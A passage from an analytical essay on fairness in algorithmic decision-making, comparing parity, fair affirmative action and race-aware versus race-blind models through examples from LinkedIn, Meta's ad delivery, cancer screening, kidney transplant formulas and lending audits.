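Parity fixes how many people get in from each group, but not which people. Dwork and colleagues warn of a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a hostile selector deliberately picks unqualified members of a group. A manager could give B's 60 places to low scorers, of whom about 12 would succeed, and cite the failures as a reason to stop admitting people from B. He could also leave places empty. Admitting only 40 high scorers from each group gives both groups a rate of 20%, but B gains nothing and A loses 40 places. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Baumann and colleagues note that measures that require only equality don't rule it out. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*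 argues that fairness measures are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In this case, requiring the scheme to fill every place and take the best scorers in each group would block both tricks.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues protect against hostile selection differently, by tying the treatment of each person in group B to that of similar people in group A. They first match everyone in B to one or more people in A, so that the matches cover A evenly, the total distance between matched people is as small as possible, and similar members of B have similar matches. The designers then choose a rule for A alone, and each person in B gets the average chance of the people she matches.

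When choosing the rule for A, the designers also count its effects on B. Let L(x, a) be the loss from giving person x the outcome a, and μ_x(y) the weight of person y from A in the match for person x from B. The loss for y becomes

L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + Σ_x μ_x(y) · L(x, a).

Leaving out the sum removes the influence of the selector's opinion of B. Dwork and colleagues suggest this when a company knows little about the group, or when the group has a special legal status because of past discrimination.

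In the training scheme, each step between score levels counts as a distance of 1, so the managers can give neighbouring levels very different chances of a place. One of the matchings with the smallest total distance pairs B's high scorers with A's high scorers, B's medium scorers half with A's high and half with A's medium scorers, and B's low scorers half with A's medium and half with A's low scorers. It is the natural choice because it moves nobody more than one level. The best rule for A gives its high scorers a 75% chance of a place and everyone else in A none. B's high scorers then also have a 75% chance, and its medium scorers have a 37.5% chance. Each group gets 60 places on average.

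| Rule | From group A | From group B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 80 high | 40 high | 96 |
| Equal opportunity | 64 high | 40 high, 16 medium | 91 |
| Parity with separate cut-offs | 60 high | 40 high, 20 medium | 90 |
| Fair affirmative action | 60 high | 30 high, 30 medium | 87 |

The last rule produces three fewer successes than ordinary parity, but a supporter of equal treatment may think the loss is justified. Separate cut-offs admit every high scorer in B but reject a quarter of the high scorers in A, who have the same prospects. Fair affirmative action gives high scorers the same chance whatever their group. It favours B only among medium scorers, who have some chance of getting in if they are in B and none if they are in A.

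### When the score is wrong

If B's medium scorers really have a 0.8 chance of success, the score understates them, perhaps because it relies on references from teachers who underrate pupils from B. Everybody admitted under parity then has a 0.8 chance, so parity does not reduce the expected number of successes, which is again 96. The same is true of the other three rules in the table.

Someone who believes in equal treatment now has reason to want B's medium scorers moved up, since the adjustment corrects a mistake about them. She should even want B to get more places than parity would give it. If the scores were accurate, 80 applicants from A and 120 from B would share the top score, and a lottery among them would give B 72 places on average, compared with 60 under parity.

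The program that admits 60 people from each group gives B a preference if B's medium scorers succeed half the time, and corrects an error if they succeed 80% of the time. The code is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of how these applicants would do. The common cut-off provides none, because it admits no medium scorers. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) describes the same difficulty in lending, where banks are unlikely to lend to people who fail their risk assessment merely to see whether they repay. It concludes that often only a trial with places or loans for randomly chosen applicants would settle the matter. The scheme's managers could set aside a few places for a lottery among medium scorers in both groups.

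Good records of outcomes don't always settle it either. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds, in both of which one group (g = 1) repays loans more often than the other (g = −1). In one world, an applicant's financial record, X₂, reflects only whether she will repay. The most accurate score is X₂ + g, which in effect profiles people by group, and removing g satisfies equalised odds. In the other world, repayment depends only on wealth, X₃, which differs between the groups. Wealth alone is the most accurate score, and satisfying equalised odds requires X₃ − g, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

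The numbers are chosen so that groups, outcomes and both pairs of scores have exactly the same joint statistics in the two worlds. An auditor who sees only those statistics can't tell whether subtracting g ends profiling or introduces a preference. She has to know what the inputs mean and what caused the differences in them.

### Accepting or questioning past outcomes

The recorded outcomes may also be unfair themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell mention firms that train a model on which employees passed probation, though some may have failed because colleagues were hostile to them. They sort fairness metrics by how each deals with such unfairness, using an imagined perfect classifier that reproduces every recorded outcome. A metric is bias-preserving if this classifier always satisfies it, since a model can then meet the metric while reproducing any unfairness in the records. All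 other metrics are bias-transforming.

They apply the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review. Eleven are bias-preserving, including calibration, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Two more, including fairness through unawareness, are bias-preserving if perfect prediction is possible without the protected attribute. The other seven, including statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, are bias-transforming. With enough places, a perfect classifier in the training scheme would admit the 112 people from A and the 88 from B who would succeed. This satisfies equal opportunity but not statistical parity, since 56% of A and 44% of B get in.

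The names "bias-preserving" and "bias-transforming" are a little misleading. Equal opportunity is classed as bias-preserving, yet it moved 16 places to group B because the scheme's score is far from perfect. Conditional parity, the bias-transforming metric that Wachter and colleagues recommend, may change nothing. It compares the groups only among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. If that respect is the score, the common cut-off already satisfies the metric, because it admits all high scorers and nobody else in either group. Someone therefore has to decide which differences may count, and that decision matters more than the type of metric.

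Wachter and colleagues accept this. They call the choice political, warn that developers may pick whatever suits them, and want companies to publish it with summary statistics. They also deny that their preferred metrics amount to affirmative action, because a persistent gap may lead an employer to discover that its criteria undervalue good applicants. The criteria do undervalue them in the version of the scheme with the faulty score, but in the original version an employer who closes the gap is giving a preference.

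### LinkedIn's re-ranking

LinkedIn built correction into the last step of ranking candidates in Recruiter, a product employers use to search for candidates. A model scores the people who meet a recruiter's criteria by the likelihood of a successful hire, and a separate program reorders them to meet a target share for each gender. If a group's target share is p, the program aims for the first k candidates to include at least kp of its members, rounded down, and at most kp, rounded up. At each position, it checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from such a group. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

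Geyik and colleagues preferred this to changing the training because it works with any model and comes after other filters, such as one that removes people who already work for the recruiter's company.

The result depends on the target. LinkedIn's target was the gender mix of everyone who met the search criteria, so if 40% of them were women, about 40% of the top results would be women. Geyik and colleagues roughly equate this with equal opportunity by treating everyone who meets the criteria as qualified. In the training scheme, the same program would give B 60 places if all 400 applicants counted as qualified, 51 or 52 if only high and medium scorers did, and 40 if only high scorers did, the same number as under the common cut-off.

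In 2018, LinkedIn ran a three-week experiment with hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users and showed the reordered lists to a randomly chosen half. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Among the top 100 candidates, the less well represented gender's typical share rose from about 77% of its target to about 99%. There was no statistically significant change in the number of messages that recruiters sent or that candidates answered favourably. By 2019, LinkedIn had decided to extend the system to all Recruiter users worldwide, but the paper can't show whether the system is still running.

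The experiment shows that LinkedIn could change who appeared at the top without evident harm to its business. But *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) objects that the experiment measured business results, not whether outcomes became more equitable. A woman who moves from 30th to 20th place gains little if the recruiter still passes over her. The paper also cites earlier research in which showing more candidates from an underrepresented group sometimes corrected skewed choices, but people's biases persisted for certain jobs.

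LinkedIn's program is also only loosely corrective. It helps whichever gender falls short, so it could move men up in a search for nurses without anyone first identifying an injustice. LinkedIn justified the program by citing economic opportunity for everyone in the global workforce and employers' demand for diverse candidates.

### Meta's housing adverts

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that Facebook's system for housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled within a week. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

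An advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see an advert, but Meta's algorithms predict who will find it relevant and so determine who sees it. Meta (2023) explains that the new system regularly measures the actual audience and is meant to bring it closer to the eligible one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the difference between the two audiences for the vast majority of housing adverts was to be at most 10% by the end of that year, in 91.7% of those adverts for sex and 81.0% for estimated race or ethnicity. Meta also planned to use the system for job and credit adverts.

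The system compares the audience that sees an ad with the audience the advertiser asked for, not with the one a more just society would produce. Its goal is therefore to undo a skew that Meta's algorithms introduced, and someone who believes in equal treatment could support that goal. She may still dislike the method, because Meta has to estimate its users' race and adjust ad delivery in response.

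Court oversight was to run until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's summary, last updated in January 2025, lists five compliance reports by an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, but doesn't include their findings.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system with real adverts. It reduced the differences between audiences but raised what advertisers paid for each person reached. They also found weaknesses in the settlement. It counts how often an advert appears rather than how many people see it, so ten showings to one woman count the same as one showing each to ten women. Its terms would let Meta apply the system only to small advertisers, although the Justice Department had said it would operate on all housing adverts. They also permit levelling down, since Meta can narrow a gap by showing an advert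 to fewer people in the group that was seeing more of it. Imana and colleagues devised an alternative method that reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so the extra expense came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

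## Whom it helps and harms to leave group membership out

Both camps are divided over predictive use, in which group membership serves only to make forecasts more accurate. Some believers in equal treatment accept it because a group-blind model can treat equally risky people differently, as in the red-car example, but stricter ones reject it. Supporters of correction have reason to welcome predictive use when it improves a disadvantaged group's chances and to resist it when it worsens them. Studies of colleges, hospitals and lenders have found both effects.

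### How a blind model goes wrong

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical firm that predicts each salesperson's future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest mark, so the ratings help to predict men's sales but not women's. A group-blind model can't make that distinction, so it will probably use the ratings, which are informative about half the staff, and therefore underestimate women's sales. A group-aware model can learn from the sales records to ignore women's ratings, without any information about the managers' prejudice.

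A little algebra gives the size of such errors. Take everyone with the same inputs. Let a be the share of them who belong to group A, and let r_A and r_B be the rates at which members of the two groups have the outcome. The best a blind model can do is to give them all the average, a·r_A + (1 − a)·r_B. Its errors are then

(1 − a)(r_B − r_A) for members of A, and a(r_A − r_B) for members of B.

Suppose 80% of the applicants with a lukewarm reference come from group A and the rest from group B. Of these applicants, 50% of those from A would succeed, compared with 70% of those from B. The blind model gives them all a 0.54 chance, which is 0.04 too high for A and 0.16 too low for B. Each member of the smaller group suffers the larger error because the model learns mostly from the other group. The scores are not calibrated within either group, but an overall check would not reveal this because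 they are right on average.

If members of B did worse than members of A with the same inputs, the blind model would overrate B and underrate A. References prejudiced against B would lead it to underrate B, while a disadvantage that the inputs miss, such as having no relatives who can lend money, would lead it to overrate B. Both can affect the same people, so only records of outcomes can show which has the larger effect.

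### College admissions

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea using a national survey that followed American pupils from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. For the 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended four-year colleges, they predicted college grades from school results and simulated admissions. They asked how many black students a college could admit while keeping the share of students with a grade average below 2.75 at 14%.

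Black students made up 7% of those admitted with a race-blind model, 11% when the researchers first adjusted the data so that black and white students had the same average on every school measure, and 19% with a race-aware model. School results predicted college grades differently for black and white students, so the blind model placed some students in the second-riskiest tenth whom the aware model correctly placed in the safest tenth. As a result, the blind model turned away black students who would have done well and admitted others who would do worse.

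A college would not reach a 19% black share just by adding race to its model. The researchers ranked black and white students separately and chose how far down each list to go, in effect using separate cut-offs. Better predictions reduced the loss in grades from this correction. If the college instead admitted everyone above a single predicted grade, the black share might fall, since black students' school and college results were lower on average. The simulation gives supporters of corrective treatment a strong reason to want a model that includes race. But believers in equal treatment would need to know what such a model does under a common cut-off, and the simulation doesn't show that. The sample of black students was also small, and everyone in it had already got into a college.

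### Cancer screening

In medicine, people with high risk scores often get help, such as an earlier scan. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of them black. White participants who reported a family history of the disease had 1.74 times higher odds of developing it than those who did not. The odds ratio for black participants was 0.98, so a reported family history did not help predict their risk.

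Poor records are a likely reason. Black participants were less likely to report a family history and more likely not to know whether they had one, although they had slightly more cancer. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, found similar gaps in the files of 522,105 primary-care patients. In a Utah health system, 42.8% of white patients and 17.3% of black patients had any family history of cancer on file, compared with 33.8% and 24.4% in a New York system. A file that mentions no cancer in the family is less reassuring if the doctor never asked.

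The blind model of Zink and colleagues gave family history the same weight for everyone, an odds ratio of 1.26. It underestimated black participants' risk and overestimated white participants'. The aware model let the weight differ by race and allowed for a higher risk among black people with no reported family history. This raised the share of black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. A clinic that screened this half would reach more black patients if it used race, without giving anyone a preference.

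Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, removed race and ethnicity from a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen women and whether to offer extra imaging. Their data covered 931,186 women. Among women who had annual mammograms, the model without race predicted 39% fewer advanced cancers than black women developed and 28% more than Asian women developed. With race, predictions matched outcomes in every group, though any model with a separate term for each group will come close to that on the data used to fit it.

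Among black women who went on to develop advanced cancer, the original model, which used race, classed 75.3% as at intermediate or high risk, compared with 47.5% for the model without race. Among Asian women who developed advanced cancer, the original model flagged only 6.1% and the model without race flagged 16.7%, although these figures rest on just 72 cancers. The original model also flagged many more black women who would stay healthy, some of whom would have needless tests and biopsies.

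Ordinary measures of accuracy can hide these effects. One common measure is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. Adding race raised it only from 0.606 to 0.613 in the colorectal study and from 0.677 to 0.682 in the breast-cancer study. Race did little to distinguish women within each group by risk, but it raised or lowered the predicted risk of whole groups. The breast-cancer model flagged 58.5% of all black women when it included race and 24.1% when it didn't.

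Results were more mixed in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023), which predicted whether colorectal cancer would return after surgery in 4,230 patients in Southern California. Without race, the model's predictions for black patients were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Adding race brought the calibration slope for black patients, which should be 1, from 1.51 down to 1.09.

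The researchers also looked at what would happen if doctors closely monitored everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. Adding race to the model would reduce the share of recurrences they missed among Hispanic patients from 12.0% to 9.2%, but increase it among white patients from 3.1% to 7.9%. The gap between the highest and lowest group false alarm rates would grow from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. A measure that weighs recurrences found against needless tests was slightly worse for black patients when the model included race. Khor and colleagues correctly conclude that race improved fairness on several measures, but it isn't clear which model is better for black patients.

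Building a separate model for each group made predictions less accurate overall, probably because some groups were small. An aware model can learn that an input means something different for black patients only if its training data includes enough of them.

### Race terms that delayed care

Many doctors want race removed from medical formulas, often because race is a social category and nobody has shown that it causes the illness in question. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a paper on welfare economics, replies that prediction requires only a statistical association, whatever explains it. A doctor can indeed use the fact that black women have more advanced breast cancer without believing that their race causes it. But an association in one population may not hold in another, and a rule based on an accurate prediction can still be harmful.

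Lung tests illustrate the first problem. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) compared equations for expected lung function with and without race. In British data, adding race to an equation that used height cut the typical error for Asian people by 48.3%. When the researchers applied the same equations to American data, adding race increased the error by 1.8% for Asian people and by 22.1% for Hispanic people. The error rose for Hispanic people because the British data had no Hispanic category and the equations treated them as "Other". "Asian" presumably covers a different mix of people in the two countries.

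The best-known harm from a race term occurred in kidney medicine. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. Older formulas raised the estimate for black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*). In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to about 20 (*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*). The adjustment would have raised a black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, so she would have had to become sicker before her waiting time began.

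In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy, required race-neutral formulas for new registrations. Since January 2023 a further rule, described in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, has required hospitals to backdate the waiting time of black candidates whom the old formula held back. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 people had gained waiting time, typically 1.7 years. The policy coincided with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates and no significant change among others. The study was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial, but a general rise in transplants is unlikely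 to explain the increase, because it would have shown up among other candidates too.

Even a strict believer in equal treatment could accept this remedy. It is open only to black candidates, but it returns waiting time they lost because a formula used their race. It also requires evidence about each person, and missing records proved a serious obstacle. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that of 274 eligible black patients at one hospital, 109 received time back, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

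Khor and colleagues cite studies in which a formula without race underestimated black patients' kidney function compared with white patients', so the race term may not have been simply a mistake. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* describes research on two newer race-free formulas. The one based on creatinine alone may narrow the racial gap in waiting time the most, while the one that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, still leaves differences. UCSF also mentions evidence that kidney disease progresses faster in black patients and that doctors refer them later. An estimate that was slightly too low for black patients might offset these disadvantages. That would be a corrective reason to choose a formula, since it would hold even if the formula was less accurate.

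Leaving race out of a medical formula can help a patient in one decision and harm the same patient in another. In 2023 American and European medical societies endorsed race-neutral equations for lung function, replacing ones that had expected lower capacity in black people. The new equations make black patients look sicker than the old ones did. Horsfall and colleagues report that the change was estimated to double the number of black adults eligible for certain disability payments and to reduce the number of eligible white adults by a quarter. But it could also disqualify more black applicants from jobs such as firefighting. When researchers gave surgeons hypothetical cases, the change cut referrals of black patients for lung-cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

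### When the outcome is a past decision

A recent study of emergency care found the opposite of the cancer results. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used records of 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department to compare models trained with and without race. All the models used age, vital signs, the patient's main complaint and similar information. Adding race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for white patients. The model was right 76.8% of the time with or without race.

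Like the screening system at St George's, the model learned to predict past decisions rather than who needed a bed. Doctors had admitted white patients in 43.4% of their visits and black patients in 28.6%. Some of that gap may reflect differences in age or illness that the model's inputs captured poorly. If some of it reflects doctors taking black patients' symptoms less seriously, the aware model has learned that habit more exactly than the blind one. Cancer registries don't have this particular problem, because a doctor's opinion of a patient doesn't affect whether the patient has a tumour, although registries can only record tumours that someone has found.

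### An audit of 79,251 loans

Loan repayment is also a fairly reliable outcome measure, but here accuracy works against black applicants. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019. Software alone set approvals and prices, without using race or sex. The researchers compared profits across groups, because a lender who prices risk accurately should earn about the same on each group even if some default more.

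The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. These gaps suggest that black borrowers and men paid too little for their level of risk and that women paid too much. The lender's desire for higher returns on riskier loans doesn't explain the gaps, because it should have made loans to black borrowers and men more profitable. The gaps also don't seem to come from some groups shopping around for better offers, since the gaps persisted in a simulation where everyone accepted the first loan they asked for.

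The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a blind model from the same inputs. The model considerably underestimated black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's, but it was well calibrated for men and for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers. The platform's score appeared to have the same errors, since at any given interest rate black borrowers defaulted more often than white ones, and women less often than men. Nobody knows exactly why, but people with the same income and credit history may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money runs short.

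A model that used group membership removed the errors. The researchers estimate that using it would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and raise them by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and stay about the same for women. US law forbids lenders from using such a model.

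The blind lending model, like the blind cancer models, underestimates black people's risk. In a clinic, a patient can miss a scan because of this mistake, but at this lender a borrower gets a cheaper loan. It is hard to call that a corrective policy, because nobody chose it and the advantage depends on gaps in the lender's data rather than on anything the borrower has suffered. Women, meanwhile, pay more than men with the same risk. If fairness means the same price for the same risk, this lender treats women unfairly and favours black borrowers, even though it doesn't know any borrower's race or sex.

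The audit has limits. The platform had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names, which may make the racial gaps look smaller than they are. Comparing profits also can't show whether a lender turns away creditworthy black applicants, because rejected applicants produce no profits to compare. But Coots and colleagues cite other studies in which credit scores underestimated black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's, so the pattern probably isn't limited to one company.

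### Missing information

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, offer a theory of why accurate use of group membership can hurt a disadvantaged group. They assume that an applicant's true merit depends on her features and not on her group, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that bring high merit. A simple model ignores some features and gives everyone who matches on the rest the same score, their average merit. They prove that adding group membership to such a model raises the average merit of the people selected and reduces the number selected from the disadvantaged group.

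They give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose it has 120 places and 200 applicants with the same test results, 100 from each group. Applicants with strong essays have a 0.8 chance of success, and the others have 0.4. Strong essays come from 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, where schools are worse.

| What the college uses | Places for A | Places for B | Expected successes |
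|---|---|---|---|
| Neither essays nor group | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| Group only | 100 | 20 | 75 |
| Everyone's essays | 68 | 52 | 88 |
| Group B's essays only | 50 | 70 | 76 |

Without essays or group membership, the college can only draw lots. If it learns who belongs to which group, it can calculate that the average applicant from A has a 0.64 chance and the average applicant from B a 0.56 chance, so it admits all of A before anyone from B. Group membership would be useless to a college that read the essays, because an applicant with a strong essay has the same prospects in either group. When the essays are missing, the college uses membership to guess their quality, which harms B's strongest writers by placing them behind everyone in A.

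Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that for any such simple model there is a more complex one that does better on both counts. In the last row, for example, the college reads only B's essays, admits the 40 strong writers and draws lots among everybody else. It gets more successes and more students from B than under the plain lottery. But a believer in equal treatment would object that A's strong writers now have only an even chance of a place, while B's are certain of one. She would prefer the college to read everyone's essays, which gives equally good applicants the same chance and produces by far the most successes. B then gets 52 places, fewer than under the lottery, so using more information does not always improve both counts.

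Several American jurisdictions barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records, hoping to help people with convictions. In a large field experiment that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew where the ban took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record guessed at it from the applicant's race.

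Group membership can help a model interpret information it has, as with the managers' ratings, or guess at information it lacks, as with the essays. Interpretation helps a disadvantaged group when prejudice or poor records have made its members look worse than they are. Guessing tends to hurt the group in a competition for places or loans, because disadvantage usually leaves its members worse off on the missing features too. The college data of Kleinberg and colleagues seem to involve mostly interpretation, and the loan data mostly guessing. The example of family history of cancer involves both, but there a guess that a patient is at high risk helps her.

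### Fewer errors or better results

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2023) prove that letting designers use group identity reduces errors for the group that has more of them. This seems at first to contradict the point above. They call a rule more accurate if its error rate falls in both groups, and fairer if the gap between the two rates shrinks. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of rules that nobody can improve on in both ways at once.

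The shape of the frontier depends on the inputs. Inputs are "group-balanced" if the rule that is best for each group makes fewer errors about that group than about the other. They are "group-skewed" if, for instance, a hospital keeps such poor records on low-income patients that even the rule best suited to them makes fewer errors about rich patients. With skewed inputs, someone who cares enough about equality may prefer a rule that makes more errors about both groups, because it narrows the gap between them. With balanced inputs, choosing such a rule is never justified, even on grounds of fairness.

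If the inputs include group identity, the designers can write a separate rule for each group and so reduce errors about poor patients without making rich patients worse off. They then have no reason to accept more errors about the worse-off group than the data make unavoidable, whatever weight they put on fairness.

The two theories are compatible because Kleinberg and Mullainathan count how many members of the disadvantaged group are admitted, while Liang and colleagues count how often the model is wrong about them. The lender's aware model would make fewer mistakes about black applicants and approve fewer of them. Someone who says that a model "works better" for a group should therefore say whether she means that it makes fewer mistakes about them or approves more of them. A more accurate model is usually also better for a patient deciding with her doctor whether to have a scan, since both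 want to know the true risk, but it can lead a lender to refuse someone who wants a loan.

Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who cares about fairness but controls only the inputs, while a company chooses the most accurate rule it can build from them. The regulator may blur an input instead of banning it, for example by letting the company see income only in broad bands. If the other inputs are group-balanced, banning group identity completely makes every such regulator worse off. If they are skewed, the ban does no harm to at least some regulators. When colleges may use group identity, excluding informative test scores makes matters worse whatever balance the regulator wants between fairness and accuracy. But a ban on using group identity, such as race, can make excluding the scores the best choice for some regulators.

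### Deciding when to include it

A strict believer in equal treatment can keep group membership out of every model, but must then accept that the breast-cancer model would miss more than half of the black women who develop advanced disease. Some people who share this outlook will want an exception for medicine, and guidance that Horsfall and colleagues describe offers a reason for one. When a model only informs a patient and her doctor, the main worry is that it may be less accurate for some groups. When it distributes something scarce, such as organs, accuracy may not be enough, because one person's higher score moves someone else down the list. An exception on these grounds would cover decisions about whether to have a scan but not the allocation of kidneys.

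People who put accuracy first, as Corbett-Davies and Goel do, would use race in both medical and lending decisions if the law allowed it. Their position is consistent, but they would have to tell black borrowers that their loans will cost more because other black borrowers with similar files have defaulted more often. Someone who holds the corrective conception will ask what caused those defaults and whether the borrowers now being charged more had already been harmed by the same causes.

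But supporters of correction can't simply defend blindness either, since it hurts black patients in the cancer studies and women in the loan study. They could include sex but not race in the lending model, and include race in the cancer models, since each choice would help a group they want to help. But this would be corrective use, even if no prediction were altered to favor a group, because the designers would be choosing inputs by who gains from them. They would need to defend it as they would defend a bonus, and decide what to do about Asian women, whose cancers the race-aware model misses more often.

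Race is sometimes left out for reasons other than the effect on patients. According to *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease omit race because readers might take its inclusion to mean that racial differences are genetic. They offer an optional measure of deprivation by zip code instead. Among the drug users the paper studied, leaving race out would have understated a typical black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. It seems better to explain the equations carefully than to give patients less accurate estimates for fear of being misunderstood.

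Better information would ease many of these conflicts. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a model that predicted whether New York defendants would miss court, using only age, the current charge and the criminal record. They estimated that courts following it could jail 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates, and that black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most. It could do this without race because judges had been making so many mistakes with the information they already had. For the loans, however, Coots and colleagues say it isn't clear which extra inputs would close the gap or whether a lender could collect them. A lender that asked applicants how much money their relatives could spare would be charging people more for having poor families.

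## Whether unequal data reflect injustice, and who must answer for it

Whether that charge would be unfair depends partly on why the families are poor. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) provides a framework for stating the assumptions people make when they interpret unequal data.

They distinguish three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities on which a college would ideally base its decision, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what the college has on record, such as her answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space contains the possible results, such as admission and rejection. A model only maps records to decisions. Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who claims that a process treats people's real qualities fairly must assume something about how those qualities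 relate to the records.

One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get": the records show people as they are. More exactly, for any two people p and q,

|d_real(p, q) − d_recorded(p, q)| ≤ ε,

where d is the distance between them and ε is a very small number. Another is "we're all equal": groups are alike beneath the data. Individuals may still differ greatly, but every group has almost the same mix of real qualities.

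If the records describe people accurately, a fair rule gives similar results to people with similar records, and forcing equal results on groups with different records is unfair to the better candidates. If the groups are alike but the records make them look different, a rule that follows the records reproduces the distortion, and avoiding discrimination means giving the groups similar results overall. Friedler and colleagues prove that each kind of rule achieves its aim under its own assumption, and they describe cases in which it fails under the other assumption.

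Data alone can't show which assumption is true. In simplified form,

recorded gap = real gap + gap added by measurement.

Suppose applicants from group B score 10 points lower on average in an entrance test. If what you see is what you get, the real gap is 10 points and measurement adds nothing. If the groups are equal, the real gap is 0 and measurement adds 10. The real gap could also be 4, with measurement adding 6, or group B could really be 2 points ahead on a test that understates its scores by 12. The 10-point gap shows that the two assumptions can't both be true, but not which one, if either, is true. Testing more people would only make the figure of 10 more certain. Evidence from outside the test can help, such as research cited by Friedler and colleagues suggesting that SAT verbal questions work differently for black test-takers. Records of how people do after admission can also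 help, unless they are flawed themselves.

The answer also depends on whether the college is looking for achievement at the time of application or for the potential an applicant had at birth, as it may do either. The same test can be accurate about achievement and misleading about potential. Friedler and colleagues use "we're all equal" for two claims: that the groups are alike, and that selectors should treat them as alike because people aren't responsible for the schools they went to. They point out that the mathematics is the same for both. The results still differ. In the training scheme, parity led to no fewer successes when the score understated group B, but to six fewer when the score was accurate.

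### Three sources of a gap

It is better to ask separately whether the records are accurate and, if they are, what caused the difference they show. Hellman (2020) makes this distinction in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, separating injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice reflected in accurate data.

Arrest records are an example of faulty measurement. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, arrests overstate the share of crime committed by black people. A hospital makes a similar mistake when it uses expected spending to decide who needs extra care, because equally sick patients may use different amounts of care. Both conceptions of fairness give people who use such data a reason to fix them. Their supporters may disagree about how, since a strict believer in equal treatment would replace a bad test rather than add points to one group's scores.

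Accurate data can record the effects of unjust conditions. A borrower may have a low wage because employers discriminated against him, and the low wage may really make him less likely to repay. Under the equal-treatment conception, the lender may use the wage, and the discrimination should be remedied in the labour market. Under the corrective conception, the discrimination is a reason to change the lending decision.

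Some differences between groups have no unjust cause. For example, applicants from group B might have less work experience because they are younger on average. Neither conception requires correcting for this. Luck egalitarians, who think nobody should be worse off through bad luck, might still want to help an applicant who fell behind because of an illness, but they would do so regardless of her group.

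A single gap can have all of these sources. Suppose that of the 10 points, faulty questions account for 3, underfunded schools for 5 and age for 2. A supporter of equal treatment would want to remove the 3 points due to faulty questions, while a supporter of correction would also want to remove the 5 due to underfunded schools, for a total of 8. Equal admission rates would require removing all 10, if the scores in both groups are spread in the same way. Selectors rarely know these shares, so people who agree about fairness may still disagree about how many points to adjust for.

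### Compounding injustice

Hellman argues that a decision-maker has a reason to care why the data are unequal, even when they are accurate and someone else committed the wrong.

1. Past injustice has left some people with traits, such as low income, that accurately predict outcomes that matter to lenders, employers and officials.
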